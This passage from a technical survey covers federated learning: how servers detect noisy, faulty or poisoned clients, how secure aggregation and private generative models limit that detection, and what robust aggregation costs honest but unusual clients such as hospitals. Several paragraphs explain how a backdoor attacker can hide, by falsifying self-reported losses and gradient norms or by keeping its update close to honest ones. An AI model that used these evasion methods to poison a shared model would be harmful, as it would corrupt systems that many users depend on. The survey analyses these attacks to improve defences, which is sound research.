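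A server that ranks models on trusted data will miss a backdoor if the data do not contain its trigger. The attacker's own loss may reveal the backdoor at first. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 20% of its images and changes their labels. Its loss under the earlier ten-class model is $0.8 \times 0.105 + 0.2 \times 4.50 = 0.98$. If the global model learns the backdoor as well as it has learned the ordinary classes, the loss on the triggered images falls to 0.105, so the client's overall loss is also 0.105 and no longer reveals the attack.

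An attacker can also lie about its measurements, because FedNS, FedNDA and the loss trend method all use numbers that clients calculate themselves. To avoid suspicion, an attacker could report a large gradient norm to FedNS, typical losses for every class to FedNDA, and a smoothly falling loss to the loss trend method. None of the three methods checks these reports against the model the client returns.

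Comparing the returned models avoids this problem, but attackers can keep their models close to honest ones. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) note in *HYDRA-FL* that this is easier when clients' data differ strongly, because the honest models then differ more from each other and a malicious one stands out less.

Mistaking poisoning for noise can also make the damage worse. FedNDA trains the clients it classifies as noisy mainly to match the global model's predictions, on the assumption that these are better than the clients' labels. Khan and colleagues studied two other methods that pull local models towards the global one. Both improved accuracy when there were no attackers, but under attack they often did worse than FedAvg, because honest clients were learning from a poisoned model. FedNDA could have the same weakness, though neither group tested it.

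### What secure aggregation hides

Under secure aggregation, each client disguises its update with random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose three clients want to send 2, 3 and 10. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. With the secret numbers 50, −20 and 7, the clients send

$$2+50-20=32,\qquad 3-50+7=-40,\qquad 10+20-7=23.$$

The total is still 15, so the server can compute the average of 5, but it cannot detect that the third client's update was much larger than the others. Real protocols disguise every model parameter this way, using numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit so that a disguised value reveals nothing about the original.

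The server then cannot compute distances between clients' models, calculate FedCRF's scores or test each model on trusted data. Clients could still send gradient norms and losses separately, but an attacker can falsify them. These measurements also reveal something about the client's data. For example, a high loss on one disease suggests that a hospital treats unusual cases of it.

Bhaskar and colleagues mention two ways to search for attackers without seeing individual updates. One computes similarities on encrypted updates. The other adapts group testing, in which a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests them together. For example, the server can number seven clients in binary, from 001 to 111, and form one group for each digit from the clients that have a 1 in that place. Client 5, or 101, belongs to the groups for the first and third digits. If it is the only harmful client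 and only those two groups have bad totals, the server can identify it. The server still needs a test that recognises a bad total, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger can go undetected here too.

### Private generative models

In 2019, Augenstein and colleagues proposed giving engineers artificial examples that resemble the data of clients for whom the model works poorly. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator needs real images, so the phones train it and the server trains the generator.

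In each round, the phones train the discriminator on their own images and on artificial ones. The server limits the size of each phone's update, sums the updates and adds random noise to the total. It then trains the generator to produce images that the improved discriminator classifies as real. The limit and the noise provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the result would be almost the same without any one user's data. Because the server needs only the total of the updates, the method can work with secure aggregation.

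Augenstein and colleagues trained two generators for the banking app with inverted images, one on phones where the classifier did badly and one on phones where it did well. Only the first generator produced characters with light and dark reversed. An engineer who compared the two generators' images could recognise the bug without seeing any customer's handwriting.

This works for faults that many clients share. Differential privacy is designed to hide what is peculiar to one user, so it should also hide one phone's broken camera. If each hospital counts as one user, it should also hide a single hospital's rare patients. To reveal label errors, the generator would have to produce labels as well as images, because the images alone would show normal cats and dogs even if the client had swapped their labels.

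When unusual but correct data are common enough to appear in the artificial examples, an engineer may recognise them as genuine, a check that none of the other measurements offers. But the engineer has to know the subject, since an artificial scan of a rare disease may look like a processing error to anyone but a specialist.

### Tested results and conjectures

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured detection or showed the effect directly, and "accuracy only" means it measured only the resulting model's accuracy. The conjectures follow from how each measurement works.

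| Measurement | Noise | Erroneous data | Unusual but correct data | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, first round | Tested: finds clients with distorted images. Accuracy only: label errors | Accuracy only: blank or artificial images. Conjecture: may miss swapped labels | Accuracy only: uneven classes. Conjecture: may flag unusual images | Conjecture: attacker reports a large norm |
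| Loss per class | Tested: finds clients with label errors | Conjecture: swapped codes raise the loss on two classes; a widely shared fault may look clean | Tested: few problems with mildly uneven classes. Conjecture: may flag unusual images | Conjecture: misses backdoors and false reports |
| Loss over rounds | Conjecture: loss stalls at a high level | Conjecture: loss jumps when a fault begins | Conjecture: loss may stall if labels conflict | Accuracy only: one client with false losses. Conjecture: misses smooth false reports |
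| Distance between models, second round | Tested: misses 30% random label errors | Tested: finds flipped labels combined with input noise. Conjecture: input faults alone | Tested: does not flag moderate skew. Conjecture: flags conflicting labels | Tested: finds fully flipped labels. Conjecture: misses copied updates |
| FedCRF reliability score | Tested: reduces weight of clients with noisy images | Conjecture: reduces weight without naming the fault | Conjecture: reduces weight of honest outliers | Tested: reduces attackers' weight, but fails to stop backdoors on FEMNIST |
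| Grouping by update similarity | Conjecture: random errors form no clear group | Tested: finds shared label schemes, less reliably rotated images | Tested: the same experiment, if the schemes are legitimate | Conjecture: groups attackers who act alike |
| Private generative model | Conjecture: shows input noise that many clients share | Tested: reveals inverted images | Conjecture: shows unusual data that many clients share | Conjecture: may show altered images if many clients hold them |

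## What exclusion costs and how much fine-tuning recovers

No measurement so far reliably separates honest outliers from bad clients, so a server that excludes outliers will sometimes exclude honest clients. Experiments with no bad clients show the harm most clearly, because every update the server discards is honest.

### Robust rules when every client is honest

Karimireddy and colleagues ran such an experiment on MNIST with 20 clients. They made some digits much rarer than others by giving each class only a fraction as many examples as the one before it. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

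| Aggregation rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |

Krum and the two medians lost between 8 and 17 percentage points when the clients' data differed. Karimireddy and colleagues explain this with an example in which each client holds a single number, either +1 or −1. If six of 11 clients hold −1 and five hold +1, the mean is −0.09, but the median and the geometric median, which are identical for single numbers, are −1. Krum also returns −1, because each client with −1 has five others that match it exactly, while each client with +1 has only four. All three rules therefore ignore the five clients with +1. Centred clipping instead returns the mean if it starts from a guess of 0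 and its limit is at least 1.

Accuracy below 90% in this experiment meant the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. A model that recognizes only three digits could score only about 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit, so the test images must have been imbalanced too. If each digit were half as common as the one ranked above it, the top two would make up 75% of the images and the top three 88%. A model can therefore reach 80% overall accuracy while failing completely on seven or eight digits.

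### Local models that beat the global one

*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) measured the harm to each client separately. The clients were 80,000 Reddit users, each with 150 to 500 posts from November 2017, and the task was to predict the next word. The model was trained on the first 90% of each user's posts and tested on the rest. In each of 5,000 rounds, 100 users trained the model, with no attackers among them. The server combined their updates with a plain average, a coordinate-wise median, or an average with limits on update size and added noise for differential privacy.

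Each user also trained a model from scratch on only their own posts. If that model was more accurate than the global model on the user's own test posts, the user had no reason to take part in federated learning. The table shows the number of such users before and after they adapted the global model to their own posts.

| Aggregation | Local model better than the global one | Local model better than the adapted one |
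|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7,377 (9.22%) | 28 (0.04%) |
| Average with differential privacy | 16,931 (21.16%) | 1,465 (1.85%) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 41,720 (52.15%) | 14,809 (18.72%) |

Yu and colleagues excluded users with very small vocabularies, very few words or mostly punctuation, so the percentages after adaptation are shares of the remaining 79,097 users.

With the median model, more than half of the users would have done better alone. When CIFAR-10 images were split unevenly among 100 simulated clients, 34 clients did better alone than with the median model, and one did better alone than with the averaged model. After adaptation, none did better alone.

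Yu and colleagues tried several ways to adapt the model. A user can fine-tune all of it or only the top layer. Another option, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the local loss:

$$F_k(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j I_j\,(v_j - w^*_j)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the user's model and $w^*$ is the global one. The penalty resembles Ditto's, but gives each parameter $j$ its own weight $I_j$, which estimates how much the global model's predictions depend on that parameter. The user's model can then differ freely from the global one in parameters that matter little to everyone else. A fourth method, knowledge distillation, trains the user's model on the global model's predictions as well as the user's own posts.

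Fine-tuning only the top layer worked best for the averaged model. For the median and private models, elastic weight consolidation was better for users whose local models had low accuracy.

Adaptation recovered only part of the accuracy lost when the server used the median instead of the average. On Reddit, the median lowered mean accuracy by 2.81 points and adaptation raised it by 2.12. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 11.89 points and the gain 6.34. Yu and colleagues describe these gains as making up for the loss, but on average the adapted median model was still less accurate than the averaged model before adaptation. Adaptation also improved the averaged model, by 2.32 points on Reddit and 2.98 on CIFAR-10. With both models adapted, the median model was therefore less accurate on average by about 3 points on Reddit and 8.5 on CIFAR-10.

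In one small test, fine-tuning also helped the global model. Yu and colleagues averaged the clients' fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models into a new global model. When clients fine-tuned for 50 passes through their local data, the global model's accuracy rose from 90.44% to 92.64%. With 100 passes, it fell to 89.22%, probably because the local models had moved too far apart.

### Why removing 7,377 users cost so little

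Yu and colleagues also retrained the averaged model without the 7,377 users who had done better alone. Mean accuracy hardly changed, going from 20.021% to 20.008%, but for the excluded users it fell from 20.301% to 20.076%.

Yu and colleagues chose these users because their local models were better than the global model, not because their loss was high, so these figures don't show that excluding high-loss clients does little harm. The original global model was slightly *more* accurate on these users than on the average user. Many of them wrote short, repetitive posts, such as "gucci gang" several times in a row, which a local model can easily learn. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the remaining users' posts were more regular but still varied enough to train a model of similar quality. Excluding a hospital with the only examples of a rare disease would be different, because no other client's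 data could replace them.

The users who stayed gained almost nothing from the removal. From the reported means, their accuracy rose by at most 0.02 points, while the removed users' accuracy fell by 0.23. Yu and colleagues also report that the new model was worse than the original for only 974 of the 72,623 users who stayed, which is surprisingly few for two separately trained models with almost the same mean accuracy.

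The median harmed the model far more, although it removed nobody, probably because it discards information from every user in every round. Suppose 30 of the 100 users in a round use a certain word, and each of their updates raises one of the word's parameters by 1. The other 70 never use the word and leave the parameter unchanged. The average raises it by 0.3, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about the word. If the server had first removed 9% of users at random, about 27 of the remaining 91 would still use the word, and the average would still be about 0.3. The median can lose everything that only a minority of users know, even when that minority is large and differs from word to word.

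This could also explain the 14,809 users whose adapted median model stayed worse than their local one. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the median kept these users from contributing to the global model at all, which made it a bad starting point for them. They did not test this directly, but the training settings are consistent with it. Fine-tuning and local training both used 100 passes through the data and the same step size, so the global model was apparently a worse starting point for these users than random parameters.

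Low accuracy on a single user is weak evidence that the user is unusual. Yu and colleagues found that the users with the highest and the lowest accuracy both tended to have few words, a pattern that chance alone could produce. A user with 1,000 words has about 100 to test on, and if the model's true accuracy is 20%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of four percentage points. A server that excluded the users with the lowest measured accuracy would exclude many whose scores were low by chance.

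### The cost of tolerating more bad clients

Many robust rules have a setting for how many bad clients to tolerate. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that raising this setting increases the worst-case error when there are no bad clients.

The earlier example, in which two of ten clients report 4 and the others report 0, shows why. A rule that tolerates two bad clients must return 0. If all ten are honest, the true mean is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.64, a quarter of the variance between clients (2.56). If four clients report 4 and the rule tolerates four bad clients, the squared error is two thirds of the variance. In general, with $K$ honest clients and a rule that tolerates $b$ bad ones, the worst-case squared error is at least $b/(K-b)$ times the variance.

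The coordinate-wise median has no such setting, so its worst-case error is always close to the maximum. With 100 clients in a round, as in the Reddit experiment, its worst-case squared error is 49/51 (about 0.96) times the variance. The median can therefore be almost one standard deviation away from the mean of the honest updates.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend this result to cases where some clients are bad. If $K_a$ clients are bad and the rule tolerates $b \ge K_a$, the factor is at least

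$$\frac{b}{K-K_a-b}.$$

If four of 16 clients are bad, the factor is 0.5 when the operator sets $b$ to 4 and 1.4 when it is set to 7. If $b$ is too low, the error may have no limit. For example, if four clients send enormous values and the trimmed mean drops only the three highest, the fourth stays in the average and can shift it by any amount.

The final model has a similar bound. Its excess loss can reach $bG^2/(2\mu(K-K_a-b))$ or more, where $G^2$ is the limit on the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ is the curvature. In the example that proves this, the bad clients behave exactly like honest ones, so all of the excess loss comes from ignoring honest clients. The best guarantee that Chen and colleagues give for an actual rule is 84 times the lower bound on the aggregation error, so the formula is more useful for comparing settings than for predicting the error.

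The trimmed mean was tested on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. In half the runs, four of the clients sent random numbers instead of updates. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the settings.

| Values dropped at each end | No bad clients, very uneven data | No bad clients, nearly even data | Four bad clients, very uneven data | Four bad clients, nearly even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
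| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When there are no bad clients, protecting against four of them lowers accuracy by 2.3 points if data is distributed nearly evenly across clients, and by 17.1 points if it is distributed very unevenly. Assuming too many bad clients is still much better than assuming too few, which drops accuracy to near the 10% expected from guessing.

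When the data were very uneven and the server dropped the four highest and four lowest values for each parameter, accuracy was higher with four bad clients than with none. This is probably because the server dropped some of the bad clients' extreme random values in place of honest ones. With no bad clients, it drops eight of the 16 honest values for each parameter, but if four bad clients all send extreme values, it drops those and only four of the 12 honest ones.

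These results give a rough estimate of when trimming is worthwhile. Suppose the operator thinks there are either no bad clients or four, and cares only about average accuracy. With very uneven data, dropping four values at each end gives better expected accuracy if the probability of four bad clients is above 28%. With nearly even data, the threshold is 3.4%. A more harmful undetected attack would lower both thresholds, while a simple check that catches absurd updates without affecting honest ones would make trimming less useful.

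### Label poisoning and the plain average

The random updates in that experiment could be arbitrarily large. A client that trains as instructed but has wrong labels can do less damage. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plain average can have a better guarantee than robust rules in this case.

Their argument compares two distances. Let $A$ be the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the mean of the honest gradients, and let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and that mean. If a share $\phi$ of the clients are poisoned, the plain average is $(1-\phi)$ times the honest mean plus $\phi$ times the poisoned mean. Its distance from the honest mean is therefore at most

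$$\phi A.$$

A robust rule does not depend on $A$, but it may leave out honest clients. Peng and colleagues show that no robust rule can guarantee a distance below the smaller of $\xi\phi/(1-2\phi)$ and $\xi$. The average therefore has a better guarantee than any robust rule if $A$ is less than $\xi/(1-2\phi)$. This threshold is $1.25\xi$ with 10% of clients poisoned and $2.5\xi$ with 30% poisoned.

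If a client can send anything, $A$ has no bound and the average has no guarantee. But wrong labels in a single-layer classifier change only the error in the predicted probabilities, which can never exceed a fixed size. Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is bounded in this case, and they also measured bounded values of $A$ in small neural networks.

When clients hold similar data, $\xi$ is small and robust rules have the advantage. But when each honest client holds a single class that no other client has, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$. Every client's gradient then favours its own class, so a poisoned client does not stand out. Averaging now achieves the best possible order of error, whatever share of the clients is poisoned. The error bound for the trimmed mean grows without limit as that share approaches one half, and the bound for FABA, which discards the updates farthest from the average,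 does so as the share approaches one third.

The experiments had ten clients, one of them poisoned. It either replaced each label $b$ with $9-b$ or chose the label that the current model considered least likely. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 broadly followed the theory:

- With evenly spread data, the average was clearly worse than the robust rules for a one-layer classifier on MNIST. For the neural networks, nearly all methods came close to the accuracy without an attack.
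- With moderately uneven data, FABA and LFighter, which clusters gradients to find flipped labels, were the best for the one-layer classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average did about as well as those two.
- With one class per client, the average was the best in every test, although it did not reach the accuracy without an attack. The trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

The one-class test is an extreme case. The poisoned client held all the training examples of its class, so even identifying it perfectly would have left no correct examples of that class. Excluding an honest client by mistake would have removed another whole class. In another test, which varied how uneven the data were, the average did better only when the data were very uneven, and its advantage shrank when the poisoned client flipped more of its labels.

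The limit on the average's squared error also grows with the square of the share of poisoned clients, $\phi^2$, so it is 25 times as large with half the clients poisoned as with a tenth. This fits the ARFL experiments from 2021, where FedAvg lost much of its accuracy when half of the clients had shuffled labels. The data in those experiments was also spread evenly across clients, which favours methods that exclude clients.

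*Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves a similar difference for unseen data. Even when the server uses a robust rule, clients that can send arbitrary updates may damage the model's performance on such data more than clients that can only alter their own data. Exclusion is therefore most justified when clients may send arbitrary updates or when wrong labels are widespread, and least justified when a few clients have wrong labels and the honest clients differ strongly.

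### Who is wrongly excluded

If attackers are rare, even an accurate detector can exclude more honest clients than attackers. Peng and colleagues mention earlier work on production systems in which fewer than 0.1% of clients were poisoned. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are attackers, and a rule catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest clients. The rule then excludes about 500 honest clients, who make up about 98% of all the clients it excludes.

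These mistakes probably don't affect all clients equally. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers on fairness, lists the misclassification of underrepresented clients as adversaries among the harms that can arise when fairness and robustness interact, citing Touat and Bouchenak (2023). In the experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, models trained with rules that compared updates likewise learned the common digits and ignored the rare ones. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* (2025) also reports that three methods for robust training can introduce unfairness.

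None of this shows how often real systems wrongly exclude minorities. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested their methods on data from their intended field. Most divided standard datasets among simulated clients, with a rare digit or a rotated image standing in for a disadvantaged group. Operators of real systems may not notice wrongful exclusion either, because the server usually has no information about the ethnicity, sex or age of the people behind the data.

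When the client is an institution, excluding it often harms the people it serves rather than those who run it, such as the patients who receive a hospital's diagnoses. Taik and colleagues criticise fairness research for confusing protection of the system with protection of its users. A server that excludes an unusual hospital may protect the global model's accuracy while making the model worse for that hospital's patients.

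A single client may also hold data from several groups of people, as Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*. Suppose 20 hospitals have 1,000 patients each. One has 400 patients from a small ethnic group, and the other 19 have ten each. Excluding the hospital with 400 removes 5% of all records but 68% of that group's records.

The excluded hospital can fine-tune the global model on its own patients, and with 400 examples from the group it may recover much of what it lost. But the 190 patients from the group at the other hospitals also get a model trained on few people like them. Local fine-tuning can do little for them, because each of those hospitals has only ten examples from the group. A hospital that joins later with no data cannot fine-tune.

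Exclusion may also drive clients away. Yu and colleagues argue that a client has a reason to take part only if it gets a better model than it could train alone. By that standard, 41,720 Reddit users had no reason to stay when the server used the median. Yu and colleagues found that removing the 7,377 users with the least to gain from the averaged model did little harm, but they did not retrain the model without the 41,720.
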